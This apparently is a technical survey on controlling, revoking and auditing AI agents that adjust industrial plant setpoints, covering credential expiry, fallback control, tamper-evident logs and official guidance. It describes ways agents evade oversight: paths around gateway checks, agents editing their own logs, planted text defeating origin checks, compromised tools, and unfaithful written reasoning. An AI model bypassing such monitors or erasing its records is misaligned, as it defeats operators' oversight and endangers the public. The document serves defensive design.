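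Checking whether the facts behind an approval still hold requires a looser test in a plant than in a software service. A software record can carry a version number that stays the same until somebody edits it, but process readings change every second, so a gateway that required the exact readings the operator saw would refuse every command. The approval should instead specify ranges, such as a minimum cooling flow and a maximum temperature, along with the recipe and the pumps that must be running. Somebody has to list these conditions in advance, and the gateway won't check any that are left out.

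Santos-Grueiro's guarantee also requires the check and the change to happen as one uninterruptible step. A database can do this, but a gateway in front of an old controller reads the cooling flow and then sends the command, and a pump can trip in between. The gap rarely matters in a slow process, but a fast process needs an interlock in the controller to protect against a trip during the gap.

### How much can happen after a revocation

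Revocation ends a grant early, but only if notice of it reaches the gateway. A gateway can verify a token offline, from its signature and expiry time, or check with the issuing server that the token has not been revoked. In Kubernetes, for example, if an administrator deletes the program that a token belongs to, a service that checks offline will accept the token until it expires. Plants still have good reason to check offline, because outside links can fail.

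The damage possible in that interval has a limit. Suppose that somebody revokes a grant when its credential has a remaining lifetime $T$. The gateway's clock may be slow by up to $e$, so the gateway may accept the credential for a time $T+e$. It also enforces a minimum interval $d$ between writes. In the worst case, the first write arrives immediately after the revocation and the others follow at $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on. The number of further writes is then at most

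$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{T+e}{d} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the largest permitted step is $s$, the setpoint can move by at most

$$|\Delta x| \le sN$$

before the credential stops working. The operating envelope may stop the movement sooner. The process itself moves by no more than the setpoint if it follows it without overshooting, but time spent at a bad setpoint can still do damage.

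Clock error can affect how long a credential lasts more than any other factor. In *OPC-UA Server Connection*, a forum thread about industrial communication software, a reply advises a user to keep the server's clock accurate to within an hour. An hour's error could let a five-minute credential last 65 minutes. Starting a timer when the gateway receives the credential avoids most of the problem, because the timer measures elapsed time and two clocks don't have to agree.

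*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) recommends limiting a credential by number of actions instead of by time. If a credential allows $n$ actions before the agent must request a new one, at most $n$ actions can follow a revocation, however fast the agent works. In a simulation of agents making 100 requests per time step, a credential lasting 60 steps let through 6,000 unauthorised requests, while one limited to 50 actions let through 50, a result that follows directly from the limit.

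A limit on the number of writes is less useful for an agent that must wait minutes between writes than for one that makes thousands of requests a second. Used alone, it also leaves an idle agent's credential valid for months. Combining it with a time limit caps further writes at the smaller of $n$ and $N$. The gateway must apply both limits to the tag as a whole, not to each sub-agent's credential.

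Old equipment may not keep up with renewals if $T$ is too short. OPC UA, the protocol that lets plants set permissions tag by tag, protects messages with keys that also expire. OPC Foundation's *5.6.2 OpenSecureChannel* advises clients to renew these keys after 75% of their lifetime. In the forum thread *Where can we change SecureChannelLifeTime setting for OPC client on Ignition?*, a user reports that one Siemens controller takes about 6 to 14 seconds to set up or renew a connection. If keys lasted one minute, a client following the 75% advice would have 15 seconds for each renewal, which leaves almost no time for a retry. A credential that only the gateway reads can have a shorter lifetime, because the controller takes no part in renewing it.

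### Commands already on their way

The bound counts writes that the gateway accepts after the revocation, but not commands that it accepted earlier and hasn't yet carried out. A request may be waiting in a queue, in a scheduled job or with a sub-agent. The laboratory gateway for NAMUR's verification of request keeps its queue on disk, so a request there could outlast the grant of the agent that sent it.

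*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how to revoke an agent's authority in three steps. The system first retires the original grant, so that nobody can derive new authority from it. Every component that can carry out a command then installs a fence, a rule that blocks anything that depends on the retired grant. Finally, the system accounts for each outstanding task and message, including messages in transit between two components whose queues both look empty. Work that another valid grant also supports can continue only after the system explicitly moves it to that grant.

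In a few tests that used no outside services, cancelling the task or retiring the grant didn't stop a command that was already scheduled, but adding fences did. The lesson is simple enough to apply in a plant, where the gateway should check the grant again when a request leaves the queue.

Zhu and Wang's system reports one of three results: all the old authority has ended, some remains, or the evidence is insufficient. It never counts a timeout as success. Their guarantee excludes physical processes, which is a large limitation in a plant. A controller that has received a new furnace temperature will keep heating towards it even after every fence is in place. Whoever revokes an agent's grant therefore also has to decide what to do with the setpoints the agent left behind.

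### Authority that shrinks when the evidence weakens

Everything so far depends on somebody deciding to revoke, or on a time that somebody chose in advance. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes adjusting an agent's authority continuously to match the evidence that it can do the job. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

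$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \;\wedge\; \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a waterworks tested its dosing agent on reservoir water and then has to switch to river water. The test report is still valid, but it no longer applies. The plant's policy might then let the agent recommend setpoints but not write them. If the plant completes successful tests on river water, the agent can regain its authority, though never beyond a ceiling that a responsible person has set.

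Each change in authority increases a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In his example, a trading agent receives authorisation for an order in epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. The gateway rejects the order from epoch 41, although nobody edited a policy or revoked a permission. A plant could use the same method for queued setpoint changes.

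Shajari tested the idea with scripted scenarios in a trading prototype connected to a simulated broker. He acknowledges that a system can reject outdated actions this way only if it observes the relevant changes. Some of those changes are easy to observe in a plant. The controller can report its operating mode, maintenance records give the date of the last calibration, and a company that runs its own model knows which version is installed. If a vendor hosts the model, the company depends on the vendor to announce changes to it.

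Process measurements are less dependable. A turbidity sensor might be used to revoke the agent's authority when river water becomes too dirty for it to handle, but if the sensor is fouled, the agent keeps its authority when it should lose it. If the same sensor is used for control and assurance, a single fault compromises both.

False alarms can also cause an agent to lose authority unnecessarily. If any one of 20 independent signals can trigger revocation, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Operators would have to take over each time, and they would soon want the signals switched off. During a storm, several genuine failures may occur together, and operators would have to take on the agent's work when they were already overloaded.

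A plant should start with a few signals that have clear values, such as the model version, the operating mode and whether calibration is overdue. The agent's authority can shrink automatically, but a person should restore it, so that control doesn't pass back and forth.

### When authority expires in the middle of a job

The main objection to expiry is that it can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, an agent's grant might expire while the agent is pumping acid from a storage tank into a smaller tank. The gateway would then block the agent's command to stop the pump, as its rules require, and the smaller tank would overflow.

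Expiry can also be unplanned. In *securitytoken has timeouted due windows date change*, a forum thread with logs from December 2014, a user reports that changing a computer's date made its OPC UA keys time out, and that every read and write then failed until he reconnected.

The gateway can prevent many such cases by refusing to start a job that the agent may not have time to finish. If a transfer can take up to 40 minutes and the grant has 30 minutes left, the agent must obtain a renewal first. But some jobs still overrun, and continuous control has no end point, so operators also need a plan for when a grant expires while the agent is still working.

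Handing over to fallback control is the safest general plan, and control systems already have a mechanism for it. *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a post on Emerson's user forum, describes how the company's DeltaV system handles outside software that sets a controller's targets. If no new value arrives within a set time, the control block "sheds" to a mode that engineers chose in advance, such as automatic mode, in which the loop keeps running on an operator's setpoint. The timer is local, so the mechanism works even when the gateway and the network have failed.

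Engineers must still choose the fallback's setpoint. After an ordinary expiry, the fallback can usually hold the agent's last value until an operator reviews it. If authority was revoked because of suspected tampering, that value is also suspect, so the fallback should move gradually to a preset one. The acid transfer needs its own sequence, which stops the pump and then closes the valve. The local controller should run it, since the agent no longer has the authority to do so.

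A grace period instead lets the agent finish a job it had already begun when its authority expired. In OPC UA, clients should accept messages secured with an expired key for up to another 25% of the key's lifetime, so that they don't lose messages that the server sent in time but the network delayed. An agent's grace period should be just as narrow, covering only the steps that complete or safely abandon the job. A grace period of length $g$ also lengthens the exposure, so $T+e$ in the bound becomes $T+g+e$. There should be no grace period if somebody revokes the grant because they distrust the agent.

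Renewal by an operator lets the agent keep working and returns the decision to a person. The gateway should prompt the operator well before expiry and show what the agent has changed, which requests the gateway refused and whether the plant's condition still matches the grant. Operators would soon press a bare "Extend?" button by reflex. If the operator doesn't answer, possibly because of an emergency, the authority should end at the original time and fallback control should take over.

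An agent that reconnects after an interruption needs current plant readings as well as a new credential. Energistics' *4.1.4 Token Expiry and Renewal*, part of a data-exchange specification, gives a client whose token has expired an hour to reconnect without losing its session. This is convenient for data transfer, but an agent controlling equipment would return with a plan based on readings up to an hour old. The gateway should therefore discard the agent's pending actions and make it read the current values before it acts.

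### Who decides when the network is down

A network failure can prevent the gateway from renewing a grant or receiving notice that somebody has revoked it. The person in charge of the shift, who can look at the equipment and operate it by hand, should decide what happens next. That decision shouldn't fall to the agent, or to a head office or vendor that can't see the plant.

The grant should give that person two powers in advance. The first is to end the agent's authority at any time, using the independent switch that operators need in any emergency. Podala Narasimha's kill switch disables an agent's identity, stops its program, isolates it from the network and closes its gateway sessions, and he advises operators to rehearse using it. The second is to extend the agent's authority once, for a short fixed time and without widening its scope, using a credential that the gateway can verify on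 site. An extension is useful when an abrupt hand-over would be riskier than another half-hour of supervised operation.

At an unstaffed pumping station, nobody can make that judgement, so the agent's authority should expire at $T$ and fallback control should take over. If head office sends a revocation during the outage, it can't assume the station has received it. Until the link returns or somebody checks on site, the result is what Zhu and Wang call indeterminate, and the company has to plan as though the agent can still write.

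## Records of autonomous actions and the laws that require them

When the link to an unstaffed pumping station comes back after an outage, somebody has to find out what the agent did in the meantime. The company needs an audit trail for this, which is a protected, time-stamped record of who did what, on which authority and with what result.

### What one entry must hold

Suppose a dosing agent at a waterworks raises the chlorine setpoint at night, and customers complain about the taste two days later. To reconstruct that one change, an investigator needs an entry along these lines:

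| Field | Example | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | dosing-agent-3, model build 14 | Whether the plant had tested this version |
| Delegating person | Shift engineer 17 | Who answers for the change |
| Grant | Grant 52, valid until 30 November | Whether the permission covered the change |
| Inputs | Outlet chlorine 0.62 mg/l; maintenance note 881 | Whether the fault lay in the data or in the choice |
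| Proposed action | Raise setpoint from 0.80 to 0.95 mg/l | What the agent wanted, if the gateway refused it |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 9 | Whether the rules were too loose or the gateway failed |
| Command sent | Write 0.95 to the setpoint tag | Whether the gateway passed on what it had approved |
| Value read back | 0.90 | What the controller really did |
| Plant state | Normal mode, both dosing pumps running | Whether the change made sense at the time |
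| Time | Proposed 03:12:08, sent 03:12:09, read back 03:12:11 | What happened first |

The controller in this example has its own upper limit, so the setpoint that took effect was 0.90 mg/l. If the log ended at the agent's command, the investigator would blame the agent for a dose that the controller never applied.

CISA and ASD's ACSC list timestamps, inputs and outputs as the contents of the audit trail for a read-only maintenance system. These are enough for a system that only gives advice, but an agent that writes setpoints also needs the fields about authority, which agent logs often lack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing logs through an automatic rule checker. Because the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

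The inputs need the most care. A reference to the source isn't enough, because somebody may later edit a maintenance note, and data historians often discard readings that barely differ from the previous one. The log can hold a hash of each input and a pointer to a stored copy of exactly what the model received. It should also name the tool that returned each piece of text. The software around the model has to supply that name, because an attacker can write a false origin into the text itself. In the replay study, one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

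Investigators can compare times from different machines only if the clocks agree. Suppose a dosing pump trips at 03:11:30 and the agent responds at 03:12:09. A gateway clock that is a minute slow will record the response at 03:11:09, before the trip, and the agent will appear to have caused the trip. The gateway, controllers and historian should therefore use the same time source.

### Why the controller's own log is not enough

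The agent's token stops at the gateway, so a controller with an event log can record at most the gateway's network address as the source of a command. If three agents and two engineers work through that gateway, the log can't show which of them made a change. The controller also has no record of requests that the gateway refused, and a run of refusals may be the earliest sign that an agent has gone wrong.

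OT devices log little, so CISA wants plants to collect evidence from other sources too, including engineering files, database queries, network traffic and process data. The controller's log is still worth keeping because the controller is a separate device from the gateway. If the controller's log shows a write at 03:12 that isn't in the gateway's log, something reached the controller by another path.

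### Protecting the record

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, whether because an attacker told it to or because it was clearing disk space. The gateway should write the log and count how often an agent has used an approval, and the agent should have no permission to change either record. Agent software may return to an earlier state after an error, and if the count is also restored to an earlier value, the agent can reuse an approval it had already used up.

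Copies of the records should leave the plant immediately, by the same one-way route as the recordings of privileged sessions. If that route is a data diode, the receiver can't request a lost entry again, so each entry needs a sequence number to show when one is missing.

A hash chain reveals later edits. The hash of each entry covers the entry itself, $r_i$, and the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

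Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but this example uses small numbers to show the principle. Setpoints are in hundredths of a milligram per litre, the starting value is $h_0 = 1$, and $H(h, r)$ is the remainder after dividing $31h + r$ by 997.

| Entry | Setpoint | Hash | Hash if somebody changes entry 2 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 540 | 520 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 873 | 253 |

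An auditor who noted 873 will get 253 from the altered log. A forger could easily invent a third entry that restores 873 with this toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

But a forger who controls the whole file can edit an entry and recompute every hash from there on, or delete the last few entries, and the chain will still look valid. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as the far side of the diode. The chain also doesn't prove that the gateway recorded every command, or that each entry was true when it was written.

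Independent network capture can reveal commands missing from the gateway's log. CISA recommends taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without loading the network or requiring changes to its switches. A tap between the gateway and the controllers copies every command on that cable, and software can read the tag and value because most of these protocols have no encryption. CISA maintains a free tool, Malcolm, that interprets common OT protocols. Every write in the capture should match one command in the log. An unlogged write suggests that something bypassed the gateway, while a logged command that doesn't appear in the capture suggests a fault or a false log. The capture can't show who asked the gateway for the change, so it doesn't replace the log.

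### Why a stated reason is not proof

Many agents explain their actions, for example "Outlet chlorine is low, so I am raising the dose." The log should keep these explanations because they can give an investigator a lead. But a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the action.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both and may do better, but I know of no rate high enough for investigators to rely on written reasoning to settle who was at fault for an accident.

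Stored inputs allow a better test. If the agent's explanation for the night-time change cites only the chlorine reading, an engineer can run the same model version on the same inputs with and without maintenance note 881. The engineer has to repeat each version of the test many times because the output varies between runs. If the agent raises the setpoint in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 2 of 20 without it, the note probably made the difference. The test is impossible if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage plants to try tools that explain AI decisions, but call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for OT.

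### Actions that never reach the gateway

A gateway can log only what passes through it. To measure how much that leaves out, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer, such as calling a tool over the network, opening a file directly or giving a task to the computer's scheduler. It then identifies which paths a control can check from each of several positions. One position is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs depend on for access to files and the network.

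| Position of the control | Paths it checks, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway for all tools, including local ones | 3 | The full request |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes, but no tool or session |

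The counts leave out paths whose result depends on how a company configures its system. Five paths get past checks at every position outside the kernel. They include background processes that keep running after a tool call ends and tasks left with a scheduler. Adding a gateway to the checks in the agent's software gives more detail about each tool call but doesn't catch any of these five paths.

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis with 15 scripted actions and no language model. They compared the control's own log with a separate kernel sensor's record of what each action did. Together, a gateway and the agent software's permission checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked far fewer actions than its position in the kernel would allow. It checked seven, stopping one of them, and missed eight, including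 every tool call, because it monitors only some kinds of kernel event.

The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the table's entries for the other 11 are based on analysis. A badly written policy may still produce the wrong decision for a "checked" action.

In a plant, the firewall can block many of the ways around the gateway. If the agent's computer can reach only the gateway, even a background process or scheduled task has to go through it to move a valve. In the test, blocking direct connections stopped both actions that tried to use one. The remaining danger is that the agent could act through another program on its computer that has its own connection to the controllers, such as engineering software. The agent's computer shouldn't have any such program.

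### Auditing an agent that runs for weeks

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent condenses older material into summaries, saves notes for later sessions and passes tasks to sub-agents. Suppose an operator tells the dosing agent on Monday not to exceed 0.90 mg/l while a filter is out of service. On Wednesday the software summarises the conversation and drops the instruction, and on Thursday the agent writes 0.95. A log of tool calls would show only a normal write. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summarisation methods kept an average of 17% of users' constraints.

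One proposal is to create a hash-chained record each time information moves. It covers eight kinds of move: reading data, assembling the model's input, summarising, saving a memory, merging memories, acting, undoing work and delegating. Each record lists the inputs, the outputs, where the information came from, who had authority and which checks the software ran.

Shah and Kathrotia built a prototype and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. They planted a fault in half of the runs, for example a dropped constraint, a reused approval or a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions.

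| Type of record | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 | Correct step identified, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Standard trace of agent activity | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| New records, fixed checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| New records, all checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The fixed checks missed only constraints that a summary had reworded, and recognising those requires a model. The links between each piece of information and its origin mattered most for finding the cause. Without them, the number of correctly identified steps fell from 118 to 58.

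These scores probably overstate the prototype's performance, because the researchers planted faults in the same kinds of move that their records cover and haven't yet tested the prototype on live agents in production. The comparison with tool-call logs is more informative, since even a carefully kept tool-call log has no place to record a lost instruction.

Storage is not a major obstacle. The records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds. If a dosing agent acts every five minutes and produces eight records each time, its records will take up about 1.2 megabytes a day, not counting the stored inputs. Checks that call a model take longer and cost more.

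### What the operator needs to see

An operator on shift has no time to search an audit trail. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with an AI system that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest adding monitoring to the screens operators already use. For each control loop, the screen should show whether the agent, a person or fallback control is in charge, the last change with its old and new values, and the time left on the agent's permission. The button for taking over should be next to this information.

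Announcing every change with an alarm would be a mistake. An agent that writes every five minutes makes 12 changes an hour, and ISA-18.2, an industry standard on alarm management, treats roughly 12 alarms an hour as the most that one operator can manage. Routine changes should appear as marks on the trend display. Alarms should be for events that need a response:

- the value read back differs from the command;
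- the agent has stopped and fallback control has taken over;
- the gateway has refused several requests in a row;
- the gateway can no longer write to its log.

In the last case the gateway should also refuse new commands from the agent, while operators' commands still go through.

Software that looks for suspicious changes adds its own alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of an agent's 288 daily writes, operators will get about 86 false alarms a month. If there is also one real fault a month, they will have to find it among the false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise plants to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true positives before relying on such a system.

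### What the law requires

None of these four sets of rules demands an entry as full as the one for the dosing agent.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Events, logged automatically | Six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III, section 1.2.1 | Manufacturers of machinery | Safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems; versions of safety software | One year for decisions, five for versions |
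| North American grid standard CIP-007, Requirement R4 | Operators of the more important grid control systems | Logins, failed attempts and malicious code | 90 days |
| US drug rules, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Companies that keep electronic records under the drug regulator's rules | Actions that create, change or delete a record | As long as the record itself |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to log events throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A water company that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating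 and electricity. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Many plant agents may fall outside the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A chlorine-dosing agent sold as an optimiser probably still counts as a safety component, because an overdose can injure people. The vendor could argue that an independent limit on the dose removes the danger, but this argument is untested.

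Agents already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 12 also does not list the fields that industrial systems must record, so a log could comply without identifying the person who delegated authority or including the value read back.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update from AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration contractors. Its recording duty for self-evolving systems covers software that performs a safety function, so it doesn't apply to a learned controller that only saves steam. It is unclear whether an agent with a fixed model counts as "self-evolving". The duty falls on the manufacturer, but a plant that substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's obligations.

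The Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as "relocated", because the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The AI Act provisions to be carried over include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the plant's duty to keep logs may be lost. An agent that is high-risk because of its role in the water supply should still be directly subject to all three articles.

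The grid rule deals more with intruders than with operations. It covers high-impact control systems and medium-impact ones at control centres, and requires 90 days of logs where the equipment can produce them. An agent that logs in once and then changes 288 setpoints may generate only one required log entry. A newer standard, CIP-015, adds monitoring of traffic inside the protected network, but its first deadlines fall in 2028.

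Drug manufacturers face the strictest rule on altering records. Their systems must produce secure, time-stamped audit trails, and a change must not obscure the earlier value. US rules generally require companies to keep production records for at least a year after a batch expires, so the audit trail for a drug with a three-year shelf life must be kept for about four years. But the audit-trail rule covers "operator entries and actions", a phrase that fits an AI agent awkwardly, and it doesn't require records of the model's inputs or of requests that the gateway refused.

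A plant should set its own retention period based on how long harm can take to appear. A log deleted after six months can't help explain a furnace tube that splits after two years. The plant should keep records of an agent's saved memories for just as long. If an agent acts in November on a note it stored in March, an investigator will need the record from March.

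## How much authority official guidance allows, from December 2025

Record-keeping laws specify what a plant must record about an agent, but not how much the agent may do. Government agencies advise on the agent's authority in two documents, one from December 2025 on AI in plants and one from May 2026 on AI agents in general.

### What the December principles allow

In their principles of 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. They do not ban such control, and they evidently expect some AI to act directly, since they explain how to supervise it. A plant can put an advisory system's recommendations through its existing change process. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies want points at which a person has to intervene. A safety threshold,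 a second sensor or a change in the plant's state can trigger the intervention. At a waterworks, an agent might need an operator's consent whenever two chlorine analysers disagree or a filter goes out of service.

The agencies are stricter about language models. They say these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because a model can make up a plausible but false answer. They don't define a safety decision. Raising the pressure at which a reactor shuts down clearly is one. Changing a chlorine setpoint may be one too, because the agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety and mention systems that deliver chemical agents. A company that wants a language-model agent to adjust dosing would have to argue that the safety decision is setting an upper limit on the dose, which the agent can't change. That argument works only if the limit is low enough to protect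 the people who drink the water.

A plant should avoid lasting inbound access, give AI its own identity in the logs, and decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before conventional control takes over. The agencies leave the numbers to the plant. In chlorine dosing, for example, conventional control might take over once outlet chlorine has been more than 0.1 mg/l off target for 20 minutes.

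The agencies also ask plants to check first whether an established technology would do the job, and to negotiate contracts that let the operator switch AI features off. They acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly cover office systems. A plant therefore has few outside benchmarks for judging a vendor's agent.

### What the May guidance adds

ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber-security agencies, so the document represents the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners. The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

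They illustrate the danger with a company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To save effort, the company gives it broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's real identity. This is the confused deputy problem again, combined with a failure to keep reviewing permissions, which is an easy mistake to make in a plant. If a maintenance agent gets write access to setpoints for a trial and nobody reviews it afterwards, whoever controls one of its tools a year later can alter the process.

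The agencies recommend giving separate agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At a waterworks, the reader would examine sensor data and maintenance notes, and the actuator would only write the setpoint. A contractor's misleading note would not reach the actuator directly, but the number in the note could still get through if the reader passed on a free-text summary. The reader should therefore send only fixed fields that the gateway can check.

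Agents should get just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions and should never change their own privileges. Every delegation needs an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants behind it. For example, the record might show that a shift supervisor authorised the dosing agent until 30 November, and that the dosing agent authorised a sub-agent to read two tags for ten minutes.

People must also decide when an agent needs approval, rather than leaving that to the agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a study based on public-sector examples, distinguishes checkpoints from escalation. At a checkpoint, the agent pauses at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. In an escalation, the agent stops because it judges that it has reached its limits. Escalation helps with cases nobody foresaw, but an agent that treats a false maintenance note as true has no reason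 to escalate. Escalation can therefore supplement a plant's checkpoints but not replace them.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and adding a human approver only when the stakes are high. If those agents run on the same model, their approval has the same weakness as dual approval by two copies of one model.

### Where the two documents differ

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
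|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Machine learning, language models and agents in OT | Mainly language-model agents in IT |
| Acting alone | Limited | Low-risk tasks only, with human approval before high-impact actions |
| Identity and credentials | A distinct AI identity in the logs | Separate keys for each agent, just-in-time credentials, expiring delegation |
| When the AI is in doubt or fails | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Stop and refer the problem to a person |

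The last row matters most in a plant. An agent that simply stops halfway through an acid transfer leaves the pump running, so the December advice is safer there. In the May document, the agencies refer readers to the December principles for governance in OT, but they don't say which advice applies when the two conflict. A company that followed both strictly would probably not let a language-model agent set a chlorine dose.

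Neither document is binding, so neither would stop the company from doing so anyway. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that anything a company does under their principles is voluntary. After an accident, though, an investigator could well ask why the company had ignored them.

Some binding sector rules limit who or what may operate equipment, though most predate AI agents:

- *Drug manufacture.* In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI, Annex 22, to its manufacturing rules. The draft would keep generative AI and language models out of critical uses. It would permit models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input.
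- *Nuclear power.* Under the long-standing US rule 10 CFR 50.54(i), only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. A presidential order of May 2025 told the regulator to overhaul its rules by November 2026, so operators need to check the current text.
- *Power grids.* The North American standard PER-003 requires certified people in real-time operating positions. Software has nonetheless adjusted generators every few seconds for decades, so the rule settles who is in charge more than what may be automatic.

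### Permission as a decision separate from ability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) offers a more precise alternative to "low-risk". It gives each system a capability level (C1 to C5) for what it can do and an allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) for what the company lets it do.

| Level | The person's part | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | Performs one bounded task |
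| A2, "instructions on" | Decides and acts | Only recommends |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Acts in steps that a person approves or can reverse, or whose harm the company can limit |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits, handles exceptions | Acts without approval of each step, sometimes irreversibly |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Makes operating decisions within that policy |

Capability sets only the maximum level, and reviewers choose a lower one if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system or not use it.

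Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could work alone at A4, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises it at A3. The other helps oil-field engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but stays at A2, because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well. Neither system sends commands to equipment, and the paper does not report any measurements of whether the levels prevented harm.

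The first system also shows why a plant should rate a group of agents as a whole. Each of its sub-agents rates C3, but together they rate C4 because they can find a fault, diagnose it and start the repair.

The scheme fits learned controllers badly. The software on JSR's distillation column would probably rate C1, since it turned readings into valve openings and did no planning. The scheme limits C1 systems to A1, yet the software moved two valves for 35 days without anyone approving each movement. However, Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which describes JSR's case better than their table does. A single level may also be too coarse for an agent that does several things. A dosing agent could have A4 for small setpoint changes, A3 for larger ones and A2 for anything involving pumps.

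### Zones, gradual steps and permanent bans

Some specialists think plants already have the rules they need. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, said in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following the IEC 62443 standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". The network will block the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the plant has allowed it. This is right about embedded AI that tries to send data to the product's maker, but it doesn't settle which values an agent may write inside its zone.

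In advice published on 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends a more gradual approach, starting with lower-risk uses and raising autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business of the IT company Advania, expects companies to loosen their limits on software that manages industrial networks in the same way, as they see it work (ETN, *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, in Finnish, "AI may not yet decide in industrial networks").

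How much evidence should each step need? Suppose an agent makes unsafe proposals at random, at an average rate $r$. The chance of seeing none during a trial of length $T$ is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rT}$$

which falls below 5% only when $rT$ is about 3 or more. Two weeks without an unsafe proposal therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 4.7 days. To rule out more than one a year, the plant would need three clean years. Even then the result would apply only to the conditions in the trial, and a dry summer says little about river water after a flood. Simulated faults can supply evidence faster, as they did for JSR. A plant that widens an agent's scope after a good month is still relying mainly on the operating envelope.

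Others would keep agents away from some equipment permanently. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, a security vendor, comes close to this view in Food Engineering, where he advises companies to isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change. The main argument for a permanent ban is that some actions can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues count a command to a chemical process as irreversible, unlike a change to software, though they don't conclude that agents must never give one. Safin and Balta add that reversibility is a property of the action itself. An operator's approval, for example, doesn't make a chemical release easier to reverse.

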